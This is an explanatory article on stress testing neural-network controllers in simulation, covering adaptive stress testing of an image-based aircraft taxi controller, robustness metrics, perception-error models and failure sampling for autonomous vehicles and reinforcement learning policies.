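# Stress testing neural-network policies and image-based controllers

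## What is tested when a neural network steers a vehicle?

Stress testing a control system means searching in a simulator for conditions that make the system fail. Engineers developed much of it for aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars, where serious failures are rare and dangerous to provoke on a real vehicle. Many of the systems now tested contain neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples, so an engineer cannot check it by reading a list of rules.

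A policy, or controller, is a function that turns observations into actions. An observation is what the controller receives, such as a vector of sensor readings or a camera image. The state is the true situation (position, heading, speed, the location of other traffic), which the controller usually has to infer. Each action changes the state, which changes the next observation, which determines the next action, in a cycle called the closed loop.

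A disturbance is a change that the tester makes to the observation, the scene or the environment during a run, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian stepping out or a few darkened pixels. A failure is a violation of a stated safety requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. A single run can refute a safety property, so these properties are natural targets for a search.

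The simulator is often a black box, meaning that the tester can start it, step it forward and read the outcome, but cannot see its equations. The tester may still have full access to the weights of the network that receives the simulator's camera images, and some test methods use this combination.

### A taxiing Cessna

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer built an image-based controller small enough to describe completely. It steers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 as the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. The controller uses only images from a camera on the right wing, which takes one per second, so the aircraft travels about 5 m between images.

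The raw picture is in colour and measures 200 by 360 pixels. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, resizes the rest to 128 by 256 pixels and converts it to greyscale. It then divides the picture into 128 square boxes and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each, which leaves an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Finally, it shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift helps the network handle changing light. It also limits the effect of disturbances, because brightening every pixel equally no longer changes the network's input.

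The network that reads this tiny image has 32 ReLU units, each of which passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Sixteen sit in a convolutional layer and eight in each of two further layers. Julian and colleagues kept the number low partly so that a neural network verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, could process it quickly. The network estimates two quantities: the crosstrack position d, in metres from the centreline, and the heading θ, in degrees away from the direction of the taxiway. A proportional control law combines them into a rudder command:

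r = 0.015d + 0.008θ

The control law and the network's last layer are both linear, so they can be combined, which makes the whole controller one function from 128 pixels to one number. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 10 m from the centreline. A run ends safely once the aircraft has travelled more than 200 m along the taxiway, which takes about 40 images if it rolls straight.

Before any stress testing, Julian and colleagues ran the controller 400 times, 100 times under each of four cloud conditions. Each run began at a random position within 5 m of the centreline, with a random heading within 20° of it, at a random time between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.287 m from the centreline and at worst 1.015 m, and its heading error was below 2° in every run.

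That is a good result for the conditions sampled, but 400 runs without a failure are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.75% in those conditions (at 95% confidence), and they set no bound for conditions outside the sample. Real taxiways have skid marks, reflective puddles and spots of paint. Julian and colleagues later steered the same aircraft off the taxiway with small changes to the pixels.

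### Why accuracy on single images is not enough

The standard way to test a network that reads images is to compare its outputs with the right answers on a recorded set. For a network that labels photographs, this comes close to measuring the job itself. When a network steers a vehicle, its errors matter through their effect on the vehicle's motion, which also changes the images the network receives next. This feedback can shrink the errors or make them grow.

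Under the taxi controller's steering law, wrong estimates can still produce the right rudder command. If the network overestimates d by 1 m and underestimates θ by 1.875° in the same image, the command is exactly right, because 0.015 × 1 equals 0.008 × 1.875. If the network instead overestimates d by 1 m in every image and the loop is otherwise stable, the aircraft settles at d = −1 m, where the command is zero. This offset is harmless on a taxiway with 10 m of room. A steady error of 10° in the heading estimate would make the aircraft settle 5.3 m from the centreline, and an error of 19° would put it past the edge.

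This arithmetic assumes that the error is the same wherever the aircraft is. In practice the error depends on the image, and the image depends on where earlier errors have put the aircraft. A recorded test set does not capture this feedback. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, explains that evaluation on recordings scores a policy in the states an expert driver reached, whereas closed-loop evaluation scores it in the states its own actions lead to.

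In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and compared each network's steering error on recorded images with the share of trips it completed. For the better half of the models, in a town and weather absent from training, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39 when the recordings came from a forward-facing camera on an expert's drives. Adding noise to the expert's steering raised it to 0.54. Using two side cameras as well raised it to 0.77, presumably because their views resemble what a car sees once it has left the expert's path.

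Two of their models had similar prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other completed most trials. Codevilla and colleagues reason that errors which vary independently from moment to moment produce slight oscillations around the right path, whereas a long-lasting bias in one direction "inevitably leads to a crash". The claim about bias is too strong, because a controller that keeps correcting for position can turn a small constant bias into a constant offset, as the taxi arithmetic shows. But they are right that an average over images ignores the order and timing of the errors, and that a single large mistake in a bend barely changes that average.

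Newer driving systems show much the same pattern. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published scores for recent planners, the components that choose a car's path. Across seven planners, the rank correlation between path error on recordings and driving score in closed loop was −0.36. Lower error tended to go with better driving, as expected, but seven data points are too few to establish a relationship or rule one out. A composite score that counts collisions, departures from the road and progress had a much stronger correlation with driving score, 0.90 across eight planners.

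Even so, the planner that ranked third on that composite score came fifth in closed loop, where it drove so cautiously that it was penalized for slowness. Wang and colleagues suggest a "snowball effect" as one mechanism. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds barely lowers a planner's score on a recording. Over a whole route, the same habit makes the car miss a green light, wait out the red, fall behind schedule and finally time out.

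A proof about a single image is limited in a similar way. A neural network verifier can prove that changing each pixel by at most δ changes the output by at most ε. For the taxi controller, this would bound the error in one rudder command. It would not show how large an error the aircraft can tolerate, or what happens when a somewhat wrong command leads to a new image and another somewhat wrong command.

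### Existence, likelihood and proof

A test of the whole loop can have several goals. One is falsification, which checks whether any failure exists by searching for a sequence of disturbances that makes the system break its requirement. Such a sequence is a counterexample, and anyone with the simulator can replay it.

For many systems, though, some failure is almost certainly possible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, so finding it reveals little about the controller. They therefore search for the most likely failure, given a probability model of the disturbances, and call this method adaptive stress testing (AST). They applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system then under development at the US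 Federal Aviation Administration, to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close.

Verification tries to prove that a system cannot fail for any starting state or disturbance in a given set. It requires a mathematical model of everything in the loop, and any proof applies to that model. The method is hard to scale because it must account for every possible run, and Lee and colleagues note that applications often simplify the model or treat only part of the system. For a camera-based controller, the model must also describe how each state produces an image, and X-Plane 11 provides no usable equation for that.

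Corso and colleagues treat a search that finds no failures as a source of confidence that grows with the amount of sampling, though such a search does not prove the system safe. A failed proof is also inconclusive, since the system may be safe and the method too weak to show it.

Finding the most likely failure is also different from estimating the probability of failure, which is the total probability of all the disturbance sequences that end in failure. A system with a vast number of possible failures can easily be more dangerous than one with a single, slightly more likely failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the total directly, because the search also finds individual failures and the most likely among them.

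### Robustness values

Searching at random is hopeless when failures are rare, so falsification tools need a number that falls as a run gets closer to disaster. They commonly take it from temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time. In this language a requirement can be as short as "distance is always positive". Its robustness value is the smallest distance that occurs at any moment of the run:

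ρ = minimum over t of distance(t)

A positive value means the run met the requirement, a negative value means the run violated it, and the size of the value gives the margin. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules for computing this value for longer formulas: "always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "and" takes the smaller of two values.

For the taxiing Cessna, let the distance be the room left before the failure line, 10 − |d|. The robustness value of a run is the smallest distance reached during it. A run that starts 4 m off the centreline and steadily closes in on it has a value of 6. If the aircraft drifts out to 9.5 m at most, the value is 0.5, and if it reaches 10.2 m, the value is −0.2.

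*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a similar example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. With one pattern of throttle inputs, the car reaches 119.6 in that time, for a robustness value of +0.42. With the throttle held fully open, it reaches 120.2, for a value of −0.21, which makes this input a counterexample. The car also passes 120 in the first run, but shortly after the 20 seconds that the requirement covers.

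Falsification then means adjusting the inputs to minimise the value until it drops below zero. Most tools use numerical search methods that need only the value, not the simulator's equations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead used a large language model, which could use signal names such as "throttle" and "brake" to help choose inputs. It needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. For six of them, it typically found a counterexample in the first simulation.

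When a requirement combines different quantities, the one with the largest values can dominate the robustness. One example is the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. At each moment, its robustness is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. For two aircraft at the same altitude and 2,000 feet apart, the horizontal term is 1,500 and the vertical term is −100, so the robustness is 1,500 and depends only on the horizontal distance. Corso and colleagues list this dominance among the reasons robustness can be hard to minimise, along with the jagged shape that nested minima and maxima give the function.

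### The objective of adaptive stress testing

The lowest robustness value belongs to the most severe violation a search can find, which may require absurd disturbances. AST looks for the most plausible violation. Write x₀, x₁, … for the disturbances at successive steps and p(x) for the likelihood of each under the tester's model. If the disturbances are independent of one another, the problem is to

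maximise p(x₀) × p(x₁) × … × p(xₜ₋₁), subject to the state at time t being a failure.

The search is done by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm finds out by trial which choices earn the most reward, or by a tree search that spends most of its simulations on promising branches. The algorithm plays against the controller: it picks a disturbance, the simulator advances one step, and a reward comes back. (Papers on AST often call the disturbances actions, since they are the searching algorithm's moves. They are distinct from the controller's own actions.) In Julian and colleagues' version the reward is

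- 0 when the run reaches a failure;
- log p(x) at each step while the run continues;
- −α − β × Dist when the run ends safely, where Dist measures how far the final state was from a failure.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the sequence with the largest sum of log-likelihoods also has the largest product.

The penalty is needed because the most likely run is normally one in which little happens. Three invented runs illustrate this. In the first, four mild disturbances with a probability of 0.9 each leave the aircraft safely on the taxiway, and their logarithms add up to −0.4. In the second, three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each cause a failure, for a sum of −6.9. The third also fails, after two disturbances with a probability of 0.05 each, for a sum of −6.0. Without a penalty, the safe run would score highest.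 If α is 1,000, both failures score far above the safe run, and the third run scores highest because its joint probability is 0.0025, against 0.001 for the second. The β term helps earlier in the search, while every run still ends safely, by giving a near miss a better score than a wide one.

Lee and colleagues use a slightly different form, with a fixed non-negative reward for a failure and a penalty equal to the miss distance when a run ends safely. In both forms, all failures count the same, whether the aircraft stops just beyond the edge line or ends up in a ditch. The total can be used to rank runs but should not be read as a failure rate, particularly when disturbances vary continuously and p is a density.

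All of this requires little from the simulator. Julian and colleagues need only four functions: load a state, advance one step under a given disturbance, report whether the run is over, and report whether it has failed. Lee and colleagues needed even less, because their collision avoidance software was a compiled program whose internal state they could neither read nor set. So they let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, and returned to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds from the start.

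The likelihood model p has to come from expert judgement or data. It determines which failure counts as the most likely, so two testers with the same simulator and controller can get different answers if they use different models for p.

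## Where can a disturbance be placed, and what makes it likely?

A tester has to decide what to disturb before assigning probabilities to disturbances. For a camera-based controller, one common choice is the observation vector, the short list of estimates (such as position and heading) that the perception software passes to the control law. Another is the image itself, pixel by pixel. In a simulator, the tester can also change named scene parameters, such as the time of day, the cloud cover or the position of a parked vehicle.

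The fourth place for a disturbance is in the latent variables of an image generator, a network trained to produce the picture a camera might record in a given state. The generator takes these variables as inputs along with the state, and they represent whatever the state doesn't determine about how the scene looks. The tester can search over them.

| Place | Numbers to choose | Usual probability model | Covers well | Covers badly |
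|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation vector | 2 per image for the taxiing Cessna | Normal distribution (bell curve) around zero for each entry | Sensor noise, offsets, missed objects | Physical causes of the errors |
| Pixels | 128 per image for the Cessna | Normal distribution for each pixel, or for the largest change | Camera noise, tampering with the image | Objects, shadows, weather |
| Scene parameters | A few, often fixed for a whole run | Uniform over a range, or frequencies from records | Weather, light, known objects | Anything the tester did not name or the simulator cannot draw |
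| Latent variables | From a few to hundreds | The normal distribution used in training | Variation present in the training images | Sights missing from the training images |

A search over observation errors has about 80 numbers to set over the 40 or so images of a taxi run, while a search over pixels has about 5,120. Larger camera images make the pixel search much larger. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, note that there are 256^(1000×600×3) possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than 4.3 million digits. They therefore describe the images by a few parameters and sample those.

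Disturbing the observation vector takes little work because the tester doesn't have to produce an image. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the perceived world as the true world plus an error, and models only the error. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) does something similar for a robot boat that collects floating waste. Its simulator calculates where a piece of waste would appear in the image rather than simulating a photorealistic camera. The tester can then add random errors to that position or a constant error to the camera's pitch.

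The drawback of adding errors to the estimates is that a search can pick errors that no image would cause. If the errors can vary freely between images, the search can put the Cessna's estimated position 4 m too far left in one image and 4 m too far right in the next, even when the two images are almost identical. The test also works only on systems that produce estimates. Julian and colleagues' combined network produces none, because it maps 128 pixels directly to a rudder command.

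In principle, pixel changes can turn any image into any other, including one with a skid mark on the taxiway, but a pixel model makes a realistic skid mark very unlikely. A real mark has a coherent shape that moves down the image and grows as the aircraft approaches, whereas the model changes each pixel independently of its neighbours and of earlier frames. Julian and colleagues leave skid marks and reflective puddles to future work.

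Scene parameters solve this problem, because the simulator draws the object correctly in every image once the tester has placed it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports 9,726 simulated scenarios in its main experiment, each with a different setting of environmental or adversarial variables, and a few drives with a real vehicle to calibrate the simulation. But somebody has to think of the parameters. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), which models perception as a function of the state and the environment, relies on experts to name the most important environmental factors. A search over those factors will not find a failure caused by a puddle if the experts left puddles out.

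A single scene parameter can also control many small changes. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) tests perception software that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Its rain model takes a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and randomly removes some of the laser returns, adds noise to others and makes some beams reflect off raindrops. The probabilities come from the physics of rain, so the tester does not have to invent one for each laser point.

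A tester who disturbs a generator's latent variables does not have to list the factors that can change, because the generator learns from data how appearance varies. However, the latent variables have no names, and changing one may alter both the light and the texture of the tarmac. The probability of a latent setting depends on the distribution used in training, which need not match how often the resulting scene occurs on a real taxiway.

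### Two likelihoods for the same pixels

Julian and colleagues judge a disturbance only by its largest pixel change, δ, and give that one number a normal distribution around zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the log-likelihoods they publish correspond to a standard deviation σ of 0.01. Leaving out a constant, the log-likelihood of a disturbance is

−δ² / (2σ²).

For a change of 0.028, about seven steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, this exponent is −3.92, whether one pixel changes by that amount or all 128 do.

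Suppose instead that each pixel varies independently with the same standard deviation. The exponent is then a sum over all the pixels:

−(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₂₈²) / (2σ²).

If every pixel changes by 0.028, each contributes −3.92 to the exponent, for a total of about −502 over 128 pixels. The exponent for ordinary noise from this model is around −64 and rarely differs from that by more than about 20.

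A largest pixel change of 0.028 is ordinary under independent noise. Any single pixel moves further than that from its true value only 0.5% of the time, but at least one of the 128 pixels does so in about 48% of images, so the median of the largest change is about 0.028. It is extremely unlikely, however, that every pixel moves that far at once, with a probability of about 10⁻²⁹³.

This matters because a search for the most harmful image within a limit tends to produce that kind of pattern. Where the network behaves linearly, changing each pixel by the full amount allowed does the most damage.

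The two models can also give opposite rankings for the same disturbances. A single bad pixel that is off by 0.3 has an exponent of −450 under either model. If only the largest change counts, the pattern above has an exponent of −3.92, so it is far more likely than the bad pixel. If pixels vary independently, the pattern's exponent is −502, so the bad pixel is more likely.

A skid mark that darkens ten pixels by 0.3 each has an exponent of −450 in the first model and −4,500 in the second. Both models therefore assign it a much lower likelihood than the all-pixel pattern, even though real taxiways have skid marks and ordinary camera noise would essentially never produce that pattern.

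Julian and colleagues' choice is still practical because it reduces the search at each step from 128 numbers to one and sorts failures by how strong a disturbance they need. It is best read as a way to limit the disturbances the tester uses, not as an estimate of how often a camera produces such images. Treating pixels as independent is also unrealistic, because shadows, glare and dirt change neighbouring pixels together.

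LiDAR data raises a related problem. In a simpler experiment, Delecki and colleagues let each laser point on a chosen vehicle disappear independently with a probability of 0.1. If n of m points disappear, the likelihood of that pattern is 0.1ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ, so each extra lost point makes the pattern nine times less likely. For a vehicle with 150 points, the most likely pattern is therefore that none disappears, yet this happens in only about one scan in seven million. On average 15 points disappear, because an enormous number of different patterns lose about that many. The most likely disturbance can therefore be much milder than anything the sensor normally produces.

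### Errors that persist

Julian et al. and Delecki et al. assume that successive disturbances are independent. This suits electronic noise, which is new in every image, but not a dirty lens or a camera mounted at a slight angle, whose effects persist between images. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in its simulation, where a measured distance is the true distance plus a systematic error for the sensor (from mounting or calibration drift) and a random error for each measurement.

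Suppose a car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead ten times, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1 m. In one failure, all ten estimates are 2 m too long. In another, one estimate is 4 m too long, the next is 4 m too short and the other eight are exact. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with zero mean, the exponents in their joint density are −20 for the steady error and −16 for the jump, so the jump is rated more likely.

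Now suppose that half of the variance comes from a fixed sensor error and half from fresh noise. If b is the standard deviation of the fixed part and s that of the fresh part, an error of a in all n estimates has the exponent

−na² / (2(s² + nb²)).

This gives −3.6 for the steady error, while the jump falls to −32. The ranking has reversed, although each estimate is as accurate as before.

Missed detections behave in the same way. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped one. The tracking software loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the car in each frame independently with probability 0.1, the chance of missing it in all 14 frames of a given stretch is 10⁻¹⁴. If it still misses the car in 10% of frames overall, but the misses come in random spells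 averaging ten frames, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%.

*The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception software, points out that hazards depend on sequences of errors, while a detector works on single frames. A safety case therefore needs an explicit rule for deriving the probability of a dangerous sequence from the frame error rate. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) says that an overestimate of distance in one frame probably makes another more likely in the next. It recommends that developers show the car is safe under this cautious assumption unless they have strong arguments against it.

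In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues replaced the perception software of Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, with an error model. They then had Apollo follow another car to a red light in simulation. The error model switched the car ahead between detected and missed using a two-state Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The researchers varied the share of time spent in each state and how long each state lasted on average.

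More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect, and Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

Repeated short gaps can be as dangerous as long ones. In another of their scenarios, Apollo kept briefly losing track of a pedestrian crossing the road, and after each loss it treated the pedestrian as a new obstacle. When this happened about half the time, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. A tester who modelled only long gaps would miss this failure.

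Adaptive stress testing can handle lasting errors without a new search algorithm. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) conditions a disturbance's probability on the simulator's state. If the tester includes the previous error in that state, the next error can depend on it. For a fixed fault, such as a badly mounted camera, a simpler method is to have the search choose the fault at the start of a run and count its likelihood once.

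### Fitting the model to measured errors

The basic way to get these probabilities from data is to run the perception software on drives where the true positions are known, subtract the truth from the output and fit a distribution to the differences. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, includes one such model for errors that change over time. The model is autoregressive, meaning each error depends partly on earlier ones, and it switches between hidden modes. Even simple autoregression has a large effect on the probabilities. If successive errors in the distance example have a correlation of 0.9, the steady 2 m error has an exponent of −2.9 instead of −20.

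The likelihood of an error also depends on the situation. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve* (2026) simulates cars that share sensor data. In its high-noise setting, the error in an object's position has a standard deviation of 0.01 + d/20 metres at distance d. A 3 m error is therefore more likely for an object 100 m away, where its exponent is −0.2, than for one 20 m away, where it is −4.4. The study assumes this formula and does not fit it to data.

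Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, fitted their model to data from the CARLA driving simulator. They drove a car towards a stationary Toyota Prius 500 times at 6 m/s and recorded whether the vision model YOLO11 detected it, giving 181,000 results. They grouped these by distance and calculated the detection rate, with a confidence interval, for each range. Because the rate also changes within a range, they estimated that change from a smooth curve and widened the intervals to account for it.

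The model was checked against 500 runs of the complete emergency braking system, each starting from a distance of 50 m at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them. For every width of distance range tried, the fitted model gave bounds on the probability of safety that contained the measured value, but a simpler model that used the detection rates without intervals never did.

The formula for the intervals treats the frames as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow if frames from the same drive mostly agree. Each 5 m-wide range contains about 4,300 frames, or roughly nine from each drive, but with such agreement the effective sample size is closer to 500. For a detection rate of 50%, the 95% interval should then be about ±4.4 percentage points, not the ±1.5 the formula gives. The model also makes each detection depend only on the current state, so it cannot represent a run of misses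 caused by glare, for example, unless glare is part of the state.

A fitted model can describe much more than whether the detector sees one object. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to imitate three object detectors on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives. The network takes the objects' true positions and a map, and produces a list of objects that the detector might report, including duplicates and objects that do not exist. It has 32 latent variables per object, drawn from a normal distribution that depends on the scene.

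For a detector called DETR3D, EMPERROR's mismatch in position errors was 0.053 (lower is better), compared with 0.479 for a normal distribution that ignores the scene. The best network that treats each object separately had a mismatch of 0.116, and one such network was slightly better than EMPERROR on heading errors.

Hanselmann and colleagues then searched the latent variables for detections that would make a planner choose a path into another object. When the model imitated a detector called BEVFormer and each latent variable was kept within three standard deviations of its mean, the share of scenes with a planned collision rose from 3.36% to 6.20%. Each sample covers a single moment, so the model does not represent how long an error lasts.

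*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) estimates how the rate of perception errors changes during a simulated drive, using the first 180 seconds to predict the number of errors in the next 20. The researchers injected errors throughout some runs and only during two separate intervals in others. Because they set the injection probabilities, the experiment tests the estimation method and does not show how often a real detector fails.

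Other recent work uses an error model chosen for mathematical convenience. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a Markov chain for missed detections with normally distributed noise that is independent over time, and derives a condition under which the average squared error of the controlled system stays bounded. The guarantee applies to a particular car only if its perception errors follow those two processes, which the paper does not check against data.

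Measurement helps least with extreme errors, which are rare in any data set and are often the ones that cause a failure. Their estimated likelihood depends heavily on the shape of the fitted distribution. For example, under a normal distribution, five errors of two standard deviations each are more likely than one error of five standard deviations, with log-likelihoods of −10 and −12.5 relative to zero error. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation has heavier tails and makes the single large error more likely, at −6.5 compared with −16.1 for the five smaller errors.

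Hanselmann and colleagues imitated DETR3D object by object, trying both a Student's t and a normal distribution with the same type of network. Student's t gave a closer match for detection precision and position, while the normal distribution was closer for heading and speed.

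## How are likely failures of deep reinforcement learning policies found through observation noise?

A deep reinforcement learning policy is a neural network that learned to act by trial and error. During training it acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for each action, while an algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the average total reward per run. Engineers then freeze the weights, and testers examine the network.

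Average reward is a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose a safe run earns 200 points and a crash earns −200. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 runs averages 199.6 points, and one that crashes once in 10,000 runs averages 199.96. If the rewards for safe runs have a standard deviation of 20, the average over 100 test runs is uncertain by about 2 points, far too much to tell the two policies apart. Even the worse policy would complete all 100 runs without a crash about 90% of the time.

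The same scarcity also limits training. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that as a policy improves, randomly chosen conditions produce fewer of its remaining failures, so the policy has less to learn from in further training.

### Adding noise to each reading

A tester can look for such failures by disturbing what the policy observes. In AST, each time step then goes as follows:

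1. The simulator computes the true observation, such as a distance of 40 m.
2. The search algorithm picks an error and adds it to the observation.
3. The frozen policy receives the altered observation and chooses an action.
4. The simulator applies that action to the true state. It returns the likelihood of the error and whether a failure has occurred.

The search algorithm turns the likelihood and the failure signal into a reward, which it uses to choose better errors in later runs. Fuzzing, by contrast, usually changes a run's starting conditions. The noise never moves the vehicle or the obstacle, so it can cause a crash only through the policy's reaction. A run without noise is a useful check, because if that run also crashes, the noise did not cause the crash.

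*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives an example with a learned policy, a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tester applies small extra forces to the cart and does not change the readings, but the loop is otherwise the same.

Some learned policies choose their actions partly at random, so the same observation noise can cause a crash in one run and not in the next. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) accounts for this by letting the disturbance affect both the policy's observations and its random choices.

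The search algorithm can itself be a deep reinforcement learning policy whose task is to make the tested policy fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used this kind of search on a simulated car. It worked more efficiently than a tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

### One large error or several small ones

Suppose a learned policy brakes for a parked car and aims to stop 3 m behind it. The policy takes five distance readings, whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m. The numbers in this example are invented.

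The policy can cause a crash in two ways. If the first reading is 6 m too long, the network briefly releases the brake and the car can no longer stop in time. If all five readings are 3 m too long, the car brakes smoothly toward a point 3 m too far ahead and touches the parked car.

Leaving out a constant, the log-likelihood of a sequence of errors is the sum of their squares divided by −8 (that is, by −2 × 2²):

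| Errors in the five readings (m) | Sum of squares | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 36 | −4.5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 45 | −5.6 |

The single large error is about three times as likely, so AST should report that one. But if the policy aimed to stop 2.5 m behind the parked car, five errors of 2.5 m would be enough. Their log-likelihood is −3.9, so AST should report them instead.

This result depends on the search using the log-likelihood as its reward. For a car at a pedestrian crossing, Koren and colleagues instead penalise each disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance, which for a single normally distributed error is the size of the error divided by its standard deviation. The penalty for the large error is then 3. The total penalty for the five errors is 7.5 if they are 3 m each and 6.25 if they are 2.5 m each, so the large error would score better in both cases. Adding up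 distances penalises large errors less, relative to small ones, than adding up squares does.

Worst-case observation attacks do not use probabilities. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks in which the attacker may replace the true observation with any other within a fixed distance ε of it. In one type, the attacker picks the observation that changes the policy's action the most, and in another, the one that leads to the action with the lowest expected future reward. In the braking example, an attacker limited to 3 m per reading could cause the crash with five small errors but not the one with a single large error. With a limit of 6 m, the attacker could make all five readings 6 m too long, a sequence with a log-likelihood of −22.5. Such attacks are a sensible test when someone may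 tamper with the sensors or when the likelihood of different errors is unknown, but they do not show which failure to expect from ordinary sensor noise.

### Learned policies and lasting errors

The braking example assumes that the errors are independent. If half of their variance came from a fixed sensor offset, the five small errors would be the more likely failure, as in the earlier example of distance estimates. Experiments suggest that whether errors are independent also matters for learned policies.

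*Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (2023) tested a drone policy with normally distributed noise, with and without a constant offset. A policy trained with a small amount of noise did better in every noisy environment than one trained without any. When the readings had a large offset and little random variation, adding artificial noise to them greatly improved the drone's success rate.

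*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) studied robot policies trained by copying demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. After training with noisy readings of an object's position, these policies also relied on the robot's sense of its own position. On recorded data, this partly protected them from errors in the object readings. In closed loop, where the policy controls the robot, none of the 15 policies that could be tested kept this protection against a lasting offset in the object readings, although seven followed it only partly. The robot's position then results from the policy's own earlier actions, so it is no longer an independent check.

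### Sampling many failures

AST searches for the single most likely failure. If the policy in the braking example could release the brake at any of the five readings, there would be five equally likely failures, and a search might keep returning the same one. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that AST tends to repeat the same types of failure and to find failures the vehicle could not have avoided. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures.

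Another approach is to sample failures in proportion to how often they would occur. If p(x) is the likelihood of a noise sequence x, the target distribution is

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest way to sample failures is Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws noise at random from the noise distribution p and keeps the runs that fail. This is exact but slow, since a failure with a probability of one in a million takes about a million runs to appear.

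The cross-entropy method is usually faster. It fits a simple distribution, such as a normal one, to the noise sequences that came closest to failure, draws new sequences from the fitted distribution and repeats. It works poorly when the failures form several separate groups or an irregular shape, because a simple distribution cannot match them.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaces the simple distribution with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random numbers into realistic examples by removing randomness in small steps. Here, each example is a sequence of disturbances.

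Their method, DiFS, first draws 10,000 sequences from p and runs each in the simulator. It trains the diffusion model on all of them, so the model starts close to p. The model also takes each run's robustness value as an input, so the tester can later use it to generate sequences for a chosen value. DiFS then sets a threshold at the median robustness value (or at the lowest 30% for the hardest problem). In each later round, it generates sequences for robustness values between the threshold and failure, simulates them, and retrains the model on only the collected sequences whose robustness does not exceed the threshold. It also lowers the threshold for the next round, and stops when the threshold reaches the failure level.

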